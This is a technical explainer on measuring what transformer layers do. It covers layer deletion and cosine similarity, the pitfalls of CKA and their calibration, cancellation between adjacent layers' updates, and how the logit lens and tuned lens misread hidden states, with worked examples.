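The shortened model almost completely lost the ability to write summaries, but someone who tested it only on BoolQ and MMLU would conclude that the deleted layers did nothing. The larger Llama2-13B kept more of this ability, and its XSum score fell only from 23.5 to 17.6. Deleting five of the 32 layers in a compressed version of Llama2-7B left its MMLU score unchanged at 43.17 but raised its perplexity from 8.03 to 11.42.

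The evidence on whether cosine identifies the right layers is mixed. Gromov and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores similarity and deletes layers from the second-to-last one backward. After retraining, this worked nearly as well as choosing layers by similarity, so most of the benefit came from choosing deep layers. Without retraining, similarity was more useful. Block Influence outperformed the other rankings that Men and colleagues tried, including one by depth, which did well on MMLU but had relatively poor perplexity. A ranking by the relative length of the update was highly competitive, as expected, since both scores depend only on $r$ when the update is orthogonal.

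*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* also finds that Block Influence is a better guide to which layers to skip than the change in effective depth, a whole-network score, when one layer is left out. The two rankings were not significantly correlated (−0.27 in OLMo-2-1B and −0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B). Two measures computed from the same hidden states can therefore rank layers differently by importance, and only deleting layers shows which measure is the better guide for pruning.

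Deleting the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, even though Men and colleagues had a mathematical argument that deeper layers should be more redundant. Deleting only that layer's attention block raised it to 7.65, and deleting only its feed-forward block raised it to 12.35. They suggest that this feed-forward block is effectively part of the output step.

Attention may explain some of the real redundancy in deep layers. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads attending strongly to the first token are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing one barely changes performance. Removing heads that attend less to the first token had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. These results are much stronger evidence of redundancy than high cosine similarity because they come from an intervention.

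*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* tests its idle layers by storing the weights of one group of layers at 4-bit precision. On a logic test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 43.2% with its 20 "active reasoning" layers compressed and 48.9% with its eight idle layers compressed. Some of that gap could come from the number of layers, but compressing only the final two gave 48.6%, so the idle layers seem to tolerate imprecise weights unusually well. This is weaker evidence than deletion, because a model could tolerate rounding errors in a layer it can't do without. On three of the four datasets, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had no layers above the study's working threshold of 0.94. The study concludes that the model has no idle phase on those tasks, but the model's updates may simply be longer relative to its running sum.

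If a model performs well after layer deletion and healing, the remaining layers may have learned to compensate for the deleted ones. Even without healing, good performance shows only that the model doesn't need the deleted layers for that particular test.

### How a few inputs can dominate CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange a whole set of inputs. Besides the formula given earlier, it has an equivalent form that makes its weaknesses easier to see. Let $X$ contain the hidden states of $n$ inputs at one layer, after centering, and let $K = XX^\top$ be the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs. Let $Y$ and $L = YY^\top$ be the same for the other layer. Then

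$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

where $\langle K,L\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is therefore itself a cosine, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out, but between two tables of dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to answer questions such as whether networks that start from different random weights learn similar representations.

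CKA doesn't remove the similarity that comes from each layer adding its update to its input. If the inputs and updates are unrelated and both spread evenly over all directions, CKA between a layer's input and output is $1/(1+r^2)$ with unlimited data, where $r$ is the ratio of the update's norm to the input's norm. This is the square of the cosine similarity between the input and output. With $r = 0.3$, CKA is still 0.92, even though the update is unrelated to the input.

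A single input can also inflate CKA if its vector is much longer than the others in both layers. If it is ten times as long, its dot product with itself is 100 times as large in each layer, and the product of the two in CKA's numerator is 10,000 times as large. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions have a CKA of about 0.43 by chance. Making one input's vector ten times as long in both sets raises CKA to about 0.88, and making it twenty times as long raises it to about 0.99, even though the other 999 inputs are still unrelated across the two sets. The two long vectors don't have to point in the same direction, because rotating either set doesn't change CKA.

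In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen and colleagues described a "block structure" in very wide or very deep trained image-recognition networks. Plots of CKA between all pairs of layers contained a large square, formed by consecutive layers that had high CKA with one another. In these layers, the first principal component held a large share of the variance, and removing it nearly eliminated the square. Each layer inside the block still transformed its input nonlinearly, so high CKA did not mean that the layers passed their input on unchanged.

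Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant component to a few inputs that had far larger values along it than the others. These inputs were the same in different layers of the block. The similarity is real in that all of these layers set the same few inputs apart, but it is poor evidence that they treat the remaining inputs alike. Massive activations could have the same effect in language models if a dataset mixes first tokens with ordinary ones. Recomputing CKA without the dominant inputs, or without the dominant component, shows how much of the similarity depends on them.

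### Chance similarity between models

CKA is also inflated when a dataset has too few inputs for the number of dimensions. The expected score for two unrelated sets of evenly spread random vectors, with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 dimensions, 0.80 for 4,096 and 0.89 for 8,192. Wider models therefore look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Lowering the expected score to 0.05 at 4,096 dimensions would take about 78,000 inputs.

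Gröger and colleagues prove that width inflates CKA even when two representations share some information. In their example, the true CKA is below 1, but for a fixed number of inputs the measured value approaches 1 as width grows. They also used the same 1,024 images to compare image models from one family that differed mainly in width. The score that shuffled data could reach increased with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

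Reporting only the best match over all pairs of layers adds to the inflation, as noted earlier. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. If the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a typical spread of $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The bound grows slowly, but deeper models are usually wider too, so $\mu$ tends to rise along with $M$. Testing each pair separately doesn't solve the problem. With a 5% false-positive rate and 100 independent pairs, at least one unrelated pair would pass with a probability of over 99%.

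Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search on shuffled data, as described earlier. They apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, which preserves the relations among those layers, and recommend at least 200 shuffles. With exactly 200 and a 5% error rate, they sort the 200 shuffled results and the real one, and take the 191st of the 201 values as the threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

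$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.85 sounds impressive, but with a threshold of 0.80 it becomes 0.25. A perfect score of 1 remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues used this method to reexamine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. The reanalysis covered 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. In each pair, the language model processed 1,024 captions and the vision model processed the matching images. The pair's score was the highest similarity between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. The table shows the correlation between that score and the language model's capability.

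| Measure | What it compares | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a formula that corrects for sample size | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbors, $k=10$ | Each input's 10 nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbors, $k=100$ | Each input's 100 nearest neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

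The Procrustes values come from a smaller set of models. The trend became much weaker for the global measures but remained for the neighbor-based ones. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of language models with video models gave a similar result, although the trend in shared neighbors was clear only for the larger video models.

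Neighbor counts were more robust partly because their chance level is low. If each of $n$ inputs has $k$ neighbors in both models and the models are unrelated, the expected share of common neighbors is $k/(n-1)$. For 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%, regardless of the models' width.

The agreement doesn't extend to exact distances between neighbors. A variant of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar gave raw scores near 1, but calibrated scores of about 0 for most pairs of models. Under this variant, each input is similar only to itself, so the table of similarities is almost the same for any dataset, and even unrelated models get a raw score near 1.

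The growth of global similarity with capability largely disappeared, but some global similarity remained. All 204 pairs scored significantly above their shuffled baselines on both global and local measures. Linear CKA still shows a moderate positive trend with capability, with a correlation of 0.45, though unbiased CKA shows none.

Calibrating against shuffled data doesn't solve the problem of dominant inputs. In the example with one vector twenty times as long as the others, shuffling almost always pairs that vector with an ordinary one, and CKA falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. The original score then looks extremely significant, although it depends on a single input.

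Shuffling is also of little use for claims that one layer of a model is redundant, because it tests only whether two sets of vectors are related at all, and two layers of the same network always are. The equal-length unrelated update is a much more demanding baseline for these claims.

### Comparing what the layers add

Researchers can also compare the layers' updates, which don't share the terms of the running sum. Patrawala and colleagues did this for seven families of models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of adjacent layers had a negative cosine, averaging about −0.2, while the updates of layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively related. Each layer therefore seemed to undo part of what the previous layer had written, especially in the first two thirds of the network. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern.

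A cosine of −0.2 between consecutive layers' updates at the same token is hard to judge without a baseline. A good baseline for other studies to use is the cosine between layer $i$'s update at one token and layer $i+1$'s update at a different token. In layers 4 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, these mismatched pairs had a mean cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. Mismatching the tokens preserves the directions common to each layer's updates and breaks only the link between two updates at the same token. If layer $i+1$ merely added a constant vector that opposed a constant part of layer $i$'s updates, the mismatched pairs would also have a clearly negative mean, so their near-zero mean rules this out as the main explanation.

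The standard deviation matters as much as the mean. If the vectors were spread evenly in 4,096 dimensions, their cosines would have a standard deviation of only 0.016, and the same cosine would look about twice as unusual. The measured standard deviation is what evenly spread vectors would have in roughly 940 dimensions, which fits the same study's finding that 500 to 800 directions hold 80% of the variance of a layer's updates.

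Patrawala and colleagues counted a pair of updates as a correction if its cosine was −0.1 or lower. They chose this cutoff because the same-token cosines have a main peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip between them at about −0.1. The cutoff is 2.9 standard deviations below the mean of the mismatched cosines. They describe a typical correction as three standard deviations below that mean, but this figure fits the cutoff better, since most corrections were between −0.15 and −0.25, or 4.5 to 7.5 standard deviations below. If the mismatched cosines are roughly normally distributed, and similar at all 31 pairs of adjacent layers, chance would produce about one correction per 20 tokens. In model-generated text, the token "sustainability" averaged 7.6 corrections per occurrence and the line break averaged 12.4.

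Updates at the same token depend on the same context, so the similarity between two layers can differ from even a good baseline without one layer responding to the other. To test for a direct response, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled layer $i$'s update before layer $i+1$ received it. Doubling the update made the cosine more negative and shrinking it made the cosine less negative, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the update entirely, the cosine became positive, most strongly in earlier layers. This is good evidence that layer $i+1$ responds directly to what layer $i$ adds, although removing a whole update puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

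The pattern also emerges during training rather than being built into the architecture. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread.

Corrections of this kind are another reason not to equate similarity with inactivity. If one layer wrote something and the next erased all of it, the cosine between the hidden states before and after the two layers would be 1, even though both layers had been active. The effect is much smaller at the levels of correction that Patrawala and colleagues found. If two updates are each 0.3 times as long as the initial hidden state and orthogonal to it, the cosine across both layers is 0.921 when the updates are orthogonal to each other and 0.935 when their cosine with each other is −0.2.

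## Why does the logit lens misread early layers?

The logit lens applies the model's output step to hidden states from any layer, but training fitted that step only to the last layer. Its errors therefore tend to be largest in early layers, where the most updates are still missing. Cosine similarity doesn't measure this problem, since two hidden states can be nearly identical by cosine even though the output step can decode only one of them. Cosine inflation often follows the opposite pattern across layers. In GPT-2, it is worst after the last layer, where the logit lens is exact.

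### What the lens leaves out

Let $S_\ell$ be the sum of everything the remaining layers will add to the hidden state $h_\ell$, so that $h_L = h_\ell + S_\ell$. With LayerNorm written out, the model's logit for token $v$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}_v = \frac{a_v\cdot(h_\ell+S_\ell)}{\sigma(h_\ell+S_\ell)} + b_v$$

and the logit lens returns

$$\mathrm{lens}_v = \frac{a_v\cdot h_\ell}{\sigma(h_\ell)} + b_v$$

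Here $a_v$ is the token's column of the unembedding matrix, multiplied by the normalization's gain and with the mean of its coordinates subtracted. The term $b_v$ is the dot product of that column with the normalization's bias, so it is the same for every input. (Models with RMSNorm usually have no such bias.)

Whether a gap between the two formulas is an error depends on what the lens leaves out. Part of $S_\ell$ is new, such as information that attention has yet to bring in from other tokens. Without that part, the lens correctly shows an unfinished prediction. But later layers may also add the same vector to every hidden state, or re-encode what is already there. Leaving out those changes makes the lens misread information that the hidden state already contains.

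The constant part is easy to calculate. Averaging $h_L = h_\ell + S_\ell$ over many tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S_\ell] = m_L - m_\ell$$

where $m_\ell$ and $m_L$ are the mean vectors of the two layers. Nothing in training pushes this difference toward zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that a model may come to rely on the average update as a bias term, which makes zero a somewhat arbitrary replacement for it.

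A model with two coordinates and two words shows both problems. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", so the lens's top prediction is "cat" when the first coordinate is larger and "dog" when the second is larger. The normalization only divides by a positive number, so it doesn't change the top prediction.

| Later layers | Text | Middle state | Lens reads | Later updates | Final state | Model predicts |
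|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | A | (5, 2) | cat | (−2, 0) | (3, 2) | cat |
| Add a constant | B | (5, 4) | cat | (−2, 0) | (3, 4) | dog |
| Rotate by 90° | A | (0, 3) | dog | (3, −3) | (3, 0) | cat |
| Rotate by 90° | B | (−3, 0) | dog | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | dog |

In each case the middle states already distinguish the two texts, but the lens gives the same word for both. Adding the average update of (−2, 0) before decoding fixes the constant but not the rotation. For the rotation, the average update is (3, 0), and adding it gives (3, 3) and (0, 0), which leave "cat" and "dog" tied for both texts. Undoing a rotation takes a matrix. The tuned lens uses a trained matrix for each layer, while the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses one estimated from derivatives.

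A long average update doesn't mislead the logit lens if it barely changes the differences between logits. In GPT-2, the offset lengths that Adler and colleagues measured imply that the average update between layers 4 and 12 has a length of at least 331. That is more than eight times the typical distance between a token's centroid and the offset at layer 4. Yet the logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, probably because much of this update lies in coordinates to which the output step gives little weight.

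### From GPT-2 to GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2020, nostalgebraist introduced the lens using a 48-layer GPT-2. *interpreting GPT* describes a typical progression from nonsense in some very early layers to words of the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive", along with nonsense such as "Garland".

In the same post, nostalgebraist also asks why the lens works at all. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave the existing representation unchanged. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and nostalgebraist noted that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly the same predictions, and be unreadable with the lens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain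 in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that early layers are more exposed to this problem because only the last layers have to align with the unembedding matrix, while earlier ones can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation.

In 2021, nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models and found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, an open family from EleutherAI. A variant that keeps the model's last layer helped:

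$$\mathrm{Norm}\big[h_\ell + F_{L-1}(h_\ell)\big]\,W_U$$

This should work well if the last layer does most of the conversion into the output code. Belrose and colleagues report that it was only partly successful. It gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need."

The lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of these models' layers, the lens's top token is often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. This is probably because the running sum still contains the input token's embedding. If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, that embedding gives its own token a high logit until the other updates outweigh it. GPT-2 shares the matrix too, but its input tokens almost never show up in the lens after the first layer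 because its updates quickly become much larger than the embeddings. In Adler and colleagues' data, the spread of the centroids grows about fourteenfold between the input and layer 4.

A logit lens grid can therefore show a developing prediction in one model and remnants of the input in another. Someone who interpreted BLOOM's grid the way nostalgebraist interpreted GPT-2's would conclude that BLOOM predicts nearly every word will repeat.

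### Bias in bits

Whether an early reading is wrong or merely unfinished is hard to judge from single examples. Belrose and colleagues therefore compare averages. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model gives token $v$, averaged over all positions in a dataset, and $q_\ell(v)$ the average probability that the lens gives it at layer $\ell$. The bias of the lens at that layer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages:

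$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average predictions differ from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the variant that keeps the last layer. If the model predicted only two words, equally often, the lens would have to give one of them an average probability of 99.9% to differ by 4 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits, although Pythia-12B is about 75 times as large.

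A bias of several bits has to come from the readout, because missing information in an early layer wouldn't cause it. If the layer contained no information about the context, the best prediction from it would be each word's overall frequency, and the bias would be 0. The bias would also be 0 with partial information, because the best prediction from $h_\ell$ is the average of the model's final predictions over all inputs that lead to $h_\ell$, and averaging these best predictions over the dataset gives back $p(v)$.

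Belrose and colleagues also conclude that successive lens readings can't be interpreted as beliefs that the model updates as evidence comes in. The biased lens's readings shift predictably away from the tokens it overrates and toward those it underrates, whereas the direction in which a rational observer's beliefs will move can't be predicted beforehand.

Low bias doesn't show that a lens is useful, since a lens that returned overall word frequencies for every input would have no bias and no value. Measuring the bias also doesn't identify its cause, because a missing constant and a rotation can both produce it. The figure of 4 to 5 bits comes from one model on which the lens was already known to fail, so it would be a poor guide to the bias in GPT-2.

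### Drift and rogue dimensions

A layer's covariance matrix ignores the mean, so it can show changes other than a constant shift. Belrose and colleagues computed this matrix for each layer of Pythia-12B and measured the cosine similarity between each pair of matrices. Two outlier dimensions appeared at layer 4 and dominated every later comparison. After they removed both, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. They also report that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer.

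We would expect this pattern under representational drift, where layers gradually re-encode the same information. But it doesn't prove drift, because the covariance also changes when layers add new information in new directions. A stronger test is whether a fixed map for each layer can recover predictions that the logit lens misses.

Rogue dimensions can also disrupt the lens through the normalization. Suppose one of 768 coordinates is 3,000 and the others are around 1, as can happen with a massive activation at the first token. The standard deviation is then about 108, so normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.01 and the large one to about 28. The lens's output then depends almost entirely on that coordinate and on $b_v$, both of which are practically the same in every text. This doesn't affect the model's own output, because massive activations shrink in the last few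 layers, before the model applies its final normalization. In the middle layers, leaving out such tokens helps with the lens, as it does with cosine similarity.

### Does the unembedding matrix favor some tokens?

The columns of the unembedding matrix are themselves anisotropic. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found that the columns in the smallest GPT-2 model have a mean cosine similarity of 0.518 with their average.

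This looks like an obvious source of error, but it can't change which tokens the lens ranks highest. Write each column as $w_v = \bar w + \tilde w_v$, where $\bar w$ is the average column. For a normalized hidden state $x$, the logit is

$$x\cdot w_v = x\cdot\bar w + x\cdot\tilde w_v$$

The first term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that centering the matrix therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. The shared direction does affect raw logits, which often determine the colors in a logit lens grid. Since $x\cdot\bar w$ varies from layer to layer, a brighter cell in a grid colored by logits need not mean a more confident prediction.

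If every hidden state at a layer contains the same vector $m$, this offset doesn't cancel. It adds a term proportional to $a_v\cdot m$ to each token's logit. The term differs between tokens but is nearly the same for every input, so the lens tends to favor the same tokens each time. This may contribute to the lens's problems on GPT-Neo. In a forum comment, Arora reported an average cosine of 0.960 between the input embeddings of GPT-Neo-125M, compared with 0.225 for the smallest GPT-2. (The 0.518 above implies at least 0.27 for GPT-2, so the two measurements probably differ in their tokens or preprocessing, but that discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.) The evidence is circumstantial because nobody in this exchange tested whether removing the offset fixes the lens.

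The lengths of the columns and the term $b_v$ can also favor certain tokens. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' analysis, the longest columns belong mostly to rare tokens, including "glitch tokens" such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which hardly ever occurred in training. These tokens also tend to have the most negative $b_v$, which keeps their probabilities low in normal use. But if a hidden state is encoded in a way that doesn't match the unembedding matrix, its dot products with the columns are close to random, and longer columns produce more extreme values. A rare token can then easily rank first despite its low $b_v$.

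Common tokens, by contrast, have an advantage because their $b_v$ tends to be higher whatever the input. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post about the Jacobian lens, concludes that common tokens do well on one of its rank-based measures whether or not a lens extracts anything real.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Darkness Visible* (2026) used 204,800 tokens to measure how often the top token from the logit lens and from a tuned lens was correct at each layer of a 12-layer model. The tuned lens's accuracy roughly indicates how much a simple map can recover from the same hidden state. The last column below gives the logit lens's shortfall as a share of the tuned lens's accuracy.

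| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 80% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 67% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 57% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 24% |

From layer 0 to layer 8, the accuracy gap between the tuned lens and the logit lens stays between about 6 and 8 percentage points, but it is a much larger share of what is recoverable in the early layers. At the last layer the two lenses agree. Part of the early gap probably reflects word frequency, since a map that always predicted the most common token would be right a few percent of the time. Even the tuned lens is right for only 9% of tokens at layer 0. Most of the early layers' low accuracy therefore comes from unfinished predictions (or from information that no such map can read), and only a small part comes from the logit lens's misreading.

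*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted the lens's top tokens by how common they are. In early layers, most were outside the 1,000 most common tokens. The study attributes this to failed decoding and notes that this group is by far the largest, with tens of thousands of tokens. A token picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would fall in that group 98% of the time. A researcher who overlooked this baseline might conclude that models begin with unusual words and move on to common ones.

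The logit lens can also misread late layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, it scored 0.002 on geography questions at layer 27 of a Qwen model, the last layer in that analysis, while a tuned lens scored 0.576. After the model's last layer, the logit lens matches the model's output exactly, so the low score was probably measured on the state entering that layer. A single layer can evidently change the representation so much that the logit lens can't read the layer's input.

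In other cases the choice of lens hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 yes/no questions and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. The check used only one random seed and a few layers, so it could have missed small effects.

### Missing words and plausible words

A hidden state may contain a word that the lens doesn't show. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, a text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word low until the very last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it. The lens can't show whether attention moved the word to this position late, or whether it arrived early in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

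The evidence is clearer in models that process images. *LatentLens* (2026) measured the share of hidden states for pieces of an image that each method could interpret. Its own method did far better than the logit lens on every model tested. A tuned lens improved on the logit lens for only one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, by 1.8 percentage points. The hidden states therefore contained interpretable information that neither lens could extract, so a tuned lens's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is absent.

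A plausible word doesn't show that the model uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the logit lens as correlational, meaning that its tokens are at most information recoverable from a hidden state, which later layers may never read. The formula at the start of this section gives the reading a limited causal meaning, because $a_v\cdot h_\ell$ remains part of the final sum. However, later updates can cancel it, and in several model families adjacent layers partly cancel each other's updates.

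Finding out whether the model uses a word requires an intervention. One option is to take a direction $u$ of length 1 that represents the word and replace the hidden state's component along it with the average for that layer:

$$h' = h + \big(u\cdot(m_\ell-h)\big)\,u$$

The remaining layers then run on $h'$. Belrose and colleagues use the average instead of zero because a direction can have a large mean that the model relies on as a constant, as happens with massive activations. An output change in the expected way is good evidence that the model uses the information along $u$. If the output doesn't change, the result is inconclusive because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route, as Barez and colleagues point out.

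## What does the tuned lens correct, and what does it add?

The logit lens decodes a hidden state as if the remaining layers would add nothing to it. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces those layers' contribution with a correction learned separately for each layer. Its predictions are much closer to the model's own output, but some of that improvement would appear even if it extracted no more information from the hidden states than the logit lens does.

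### A constant, then a matrix

The first step is to add a learned vector $b_\ell$ to the hidden state before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

This vector stands in for the average of what the remaining layers add. In the two-word model described earlier, such a vector corrected a constant shift but not a rotation. The rotation in that model takes the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$, so the second step multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

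$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix and the vector together form the layer's translator. In Pythia-12B, whose hidden states have 5,120 coordinates, a translator contains about 26 million numbers. A separate unembedding matrix for each layer would contain roughly ten times as many, and Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices take longer to train and often predict worse. The method requires only a running sum that each layer adds to, so *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) also applies it to recurrent networks.

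Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the translators to match its final distribution $p$ rather than the actual next token. The loss at one position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $q$ is the lens's distribution. The bias of the logit lens is also a KL divergence, but it compares average predictions instead of single ones. The training loss grows without limit as $q(v)$ approaches zero for a token $v$ with $p(v) > 0$. Because the target is the model's own prediction, training doesn't encourage the translator to learn facts about the text that the model hasn't learned.

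Each translator starts as the identity matrix with a zero vector, so it is initially equivalent to the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens, mostly from text held out of the model's training data, and used weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that their code stores only the matrix's deviation from the identity. Weight decay therefore pulls the matrix toward the identity, and the matrix moves away only where doing so lowers the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

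### Tests against the logit lens and the model

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia. In BLOOM-560M, it kept this advantage when both lenses retained the model's last layer. Its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was also far below the logit lens's 4 to 5 bits. These results could come from a better reading of each hidden state or from better guesses about the output in general, so Belrose and colleagues' other tests matter more.

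One test applies a translator to a layer it was not trained on and measures the transfer penalty, which is its loss on the new layer minus its loss on the layer it was trained on. In Pythia-12B, penalties were small between nearby layers and larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (rank correlation of −0.78). We would expect this if the translators correct for representational drift. However, the penalty also depends on how much information the new layer contains about the output, since any translator should do worse on a layer with less. This may partly explain why translators trained on layers with Pythia's two outlier dimensions did worse on the earlier layers without them than the other way round.

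Translators also transfer between related models. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA-13B and used them on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. The KL divergence on general text was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself, and the two did not differ significantly on a set of conversations.

The most direct test intervenes on the model. Belrose and colleagues defined the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as the expected change in the function's output when they erase that direction:

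$$\sigma(v;f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

Here $r(h,v)$ is the hidden state with its component along $v$ set to the dataset average. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then erased each direction from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with their influence on the model's output. No direction had a strong effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

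They also checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. The resulting changes in the two outputs were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information that the model also uses, at least in later layers (layer 18 is three quarters of the way through Pythia-410M). But it can't validate the learned constant, because erasing a direction from $h$ leaves $b$ unchanged. If a lens's output didn't depend on its input at all, every direction would have an influence of zero.

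A control in the same paper shows that the tuned lens can improve a score without any meaningful input. Belrose and colleagues decoded a small Pythia model's weight matrices into lists of tokens and scored each list by how similar its tokens were in meaning. For one set of attention weights, switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens raised the average score from 0.075 to 0.124. For randomly shuffled weights, it rose from 0.070 to 0.116, so nearly all the gain was unrelated to what the weights encode. The gap between real and shuffled weights was smaller with the tuned lens in three of the paper's eight comparisons, although Belrose and colleagues write that it was consistently larger.

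### The best readout that ignores its input

How well could a lens do without using the hidden state at all? Suppose it returns the same distribution $q$ for every input. Let $p_x$ be the model's final distribution in context $x$, and $\bar p$ the average of $p_x$ over all contexts. Writing $\log(p_x/q)$ as $\log(p_x/\bar p) + \log(\bar p/q)$ and averaging over contexts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

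The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$. The second is the readout's bias, which is zero only if $q = \bar p$. So the best constant readout returns the model's average output distribution, in which common words and punctuation marks have the highest probabilities.

Consider a model with three tokens, "the", "cat" and "ran", and three equally common contexts. Its final probabilities for the tokens, in that order, are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) in one context, (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) in another and (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) in the last. The average is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). The table compares three readouts that ignore the context:

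| Constant readout | Top token | Bias (bits) | Average KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | cat | 1.07 | 1.62 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | none | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | the | 0 | 0.55 |

The bottom row's readout has an average KL divergence two thirds lower than the top row's, although neither readout contains any information about the context. Both match the model's top token in one context out of three. The best constant readout ranks "the" first in all three contexts, while the model does so in only one. Someone who mistook this readout for an early layer's would conclude that the layer predicts frequent words.

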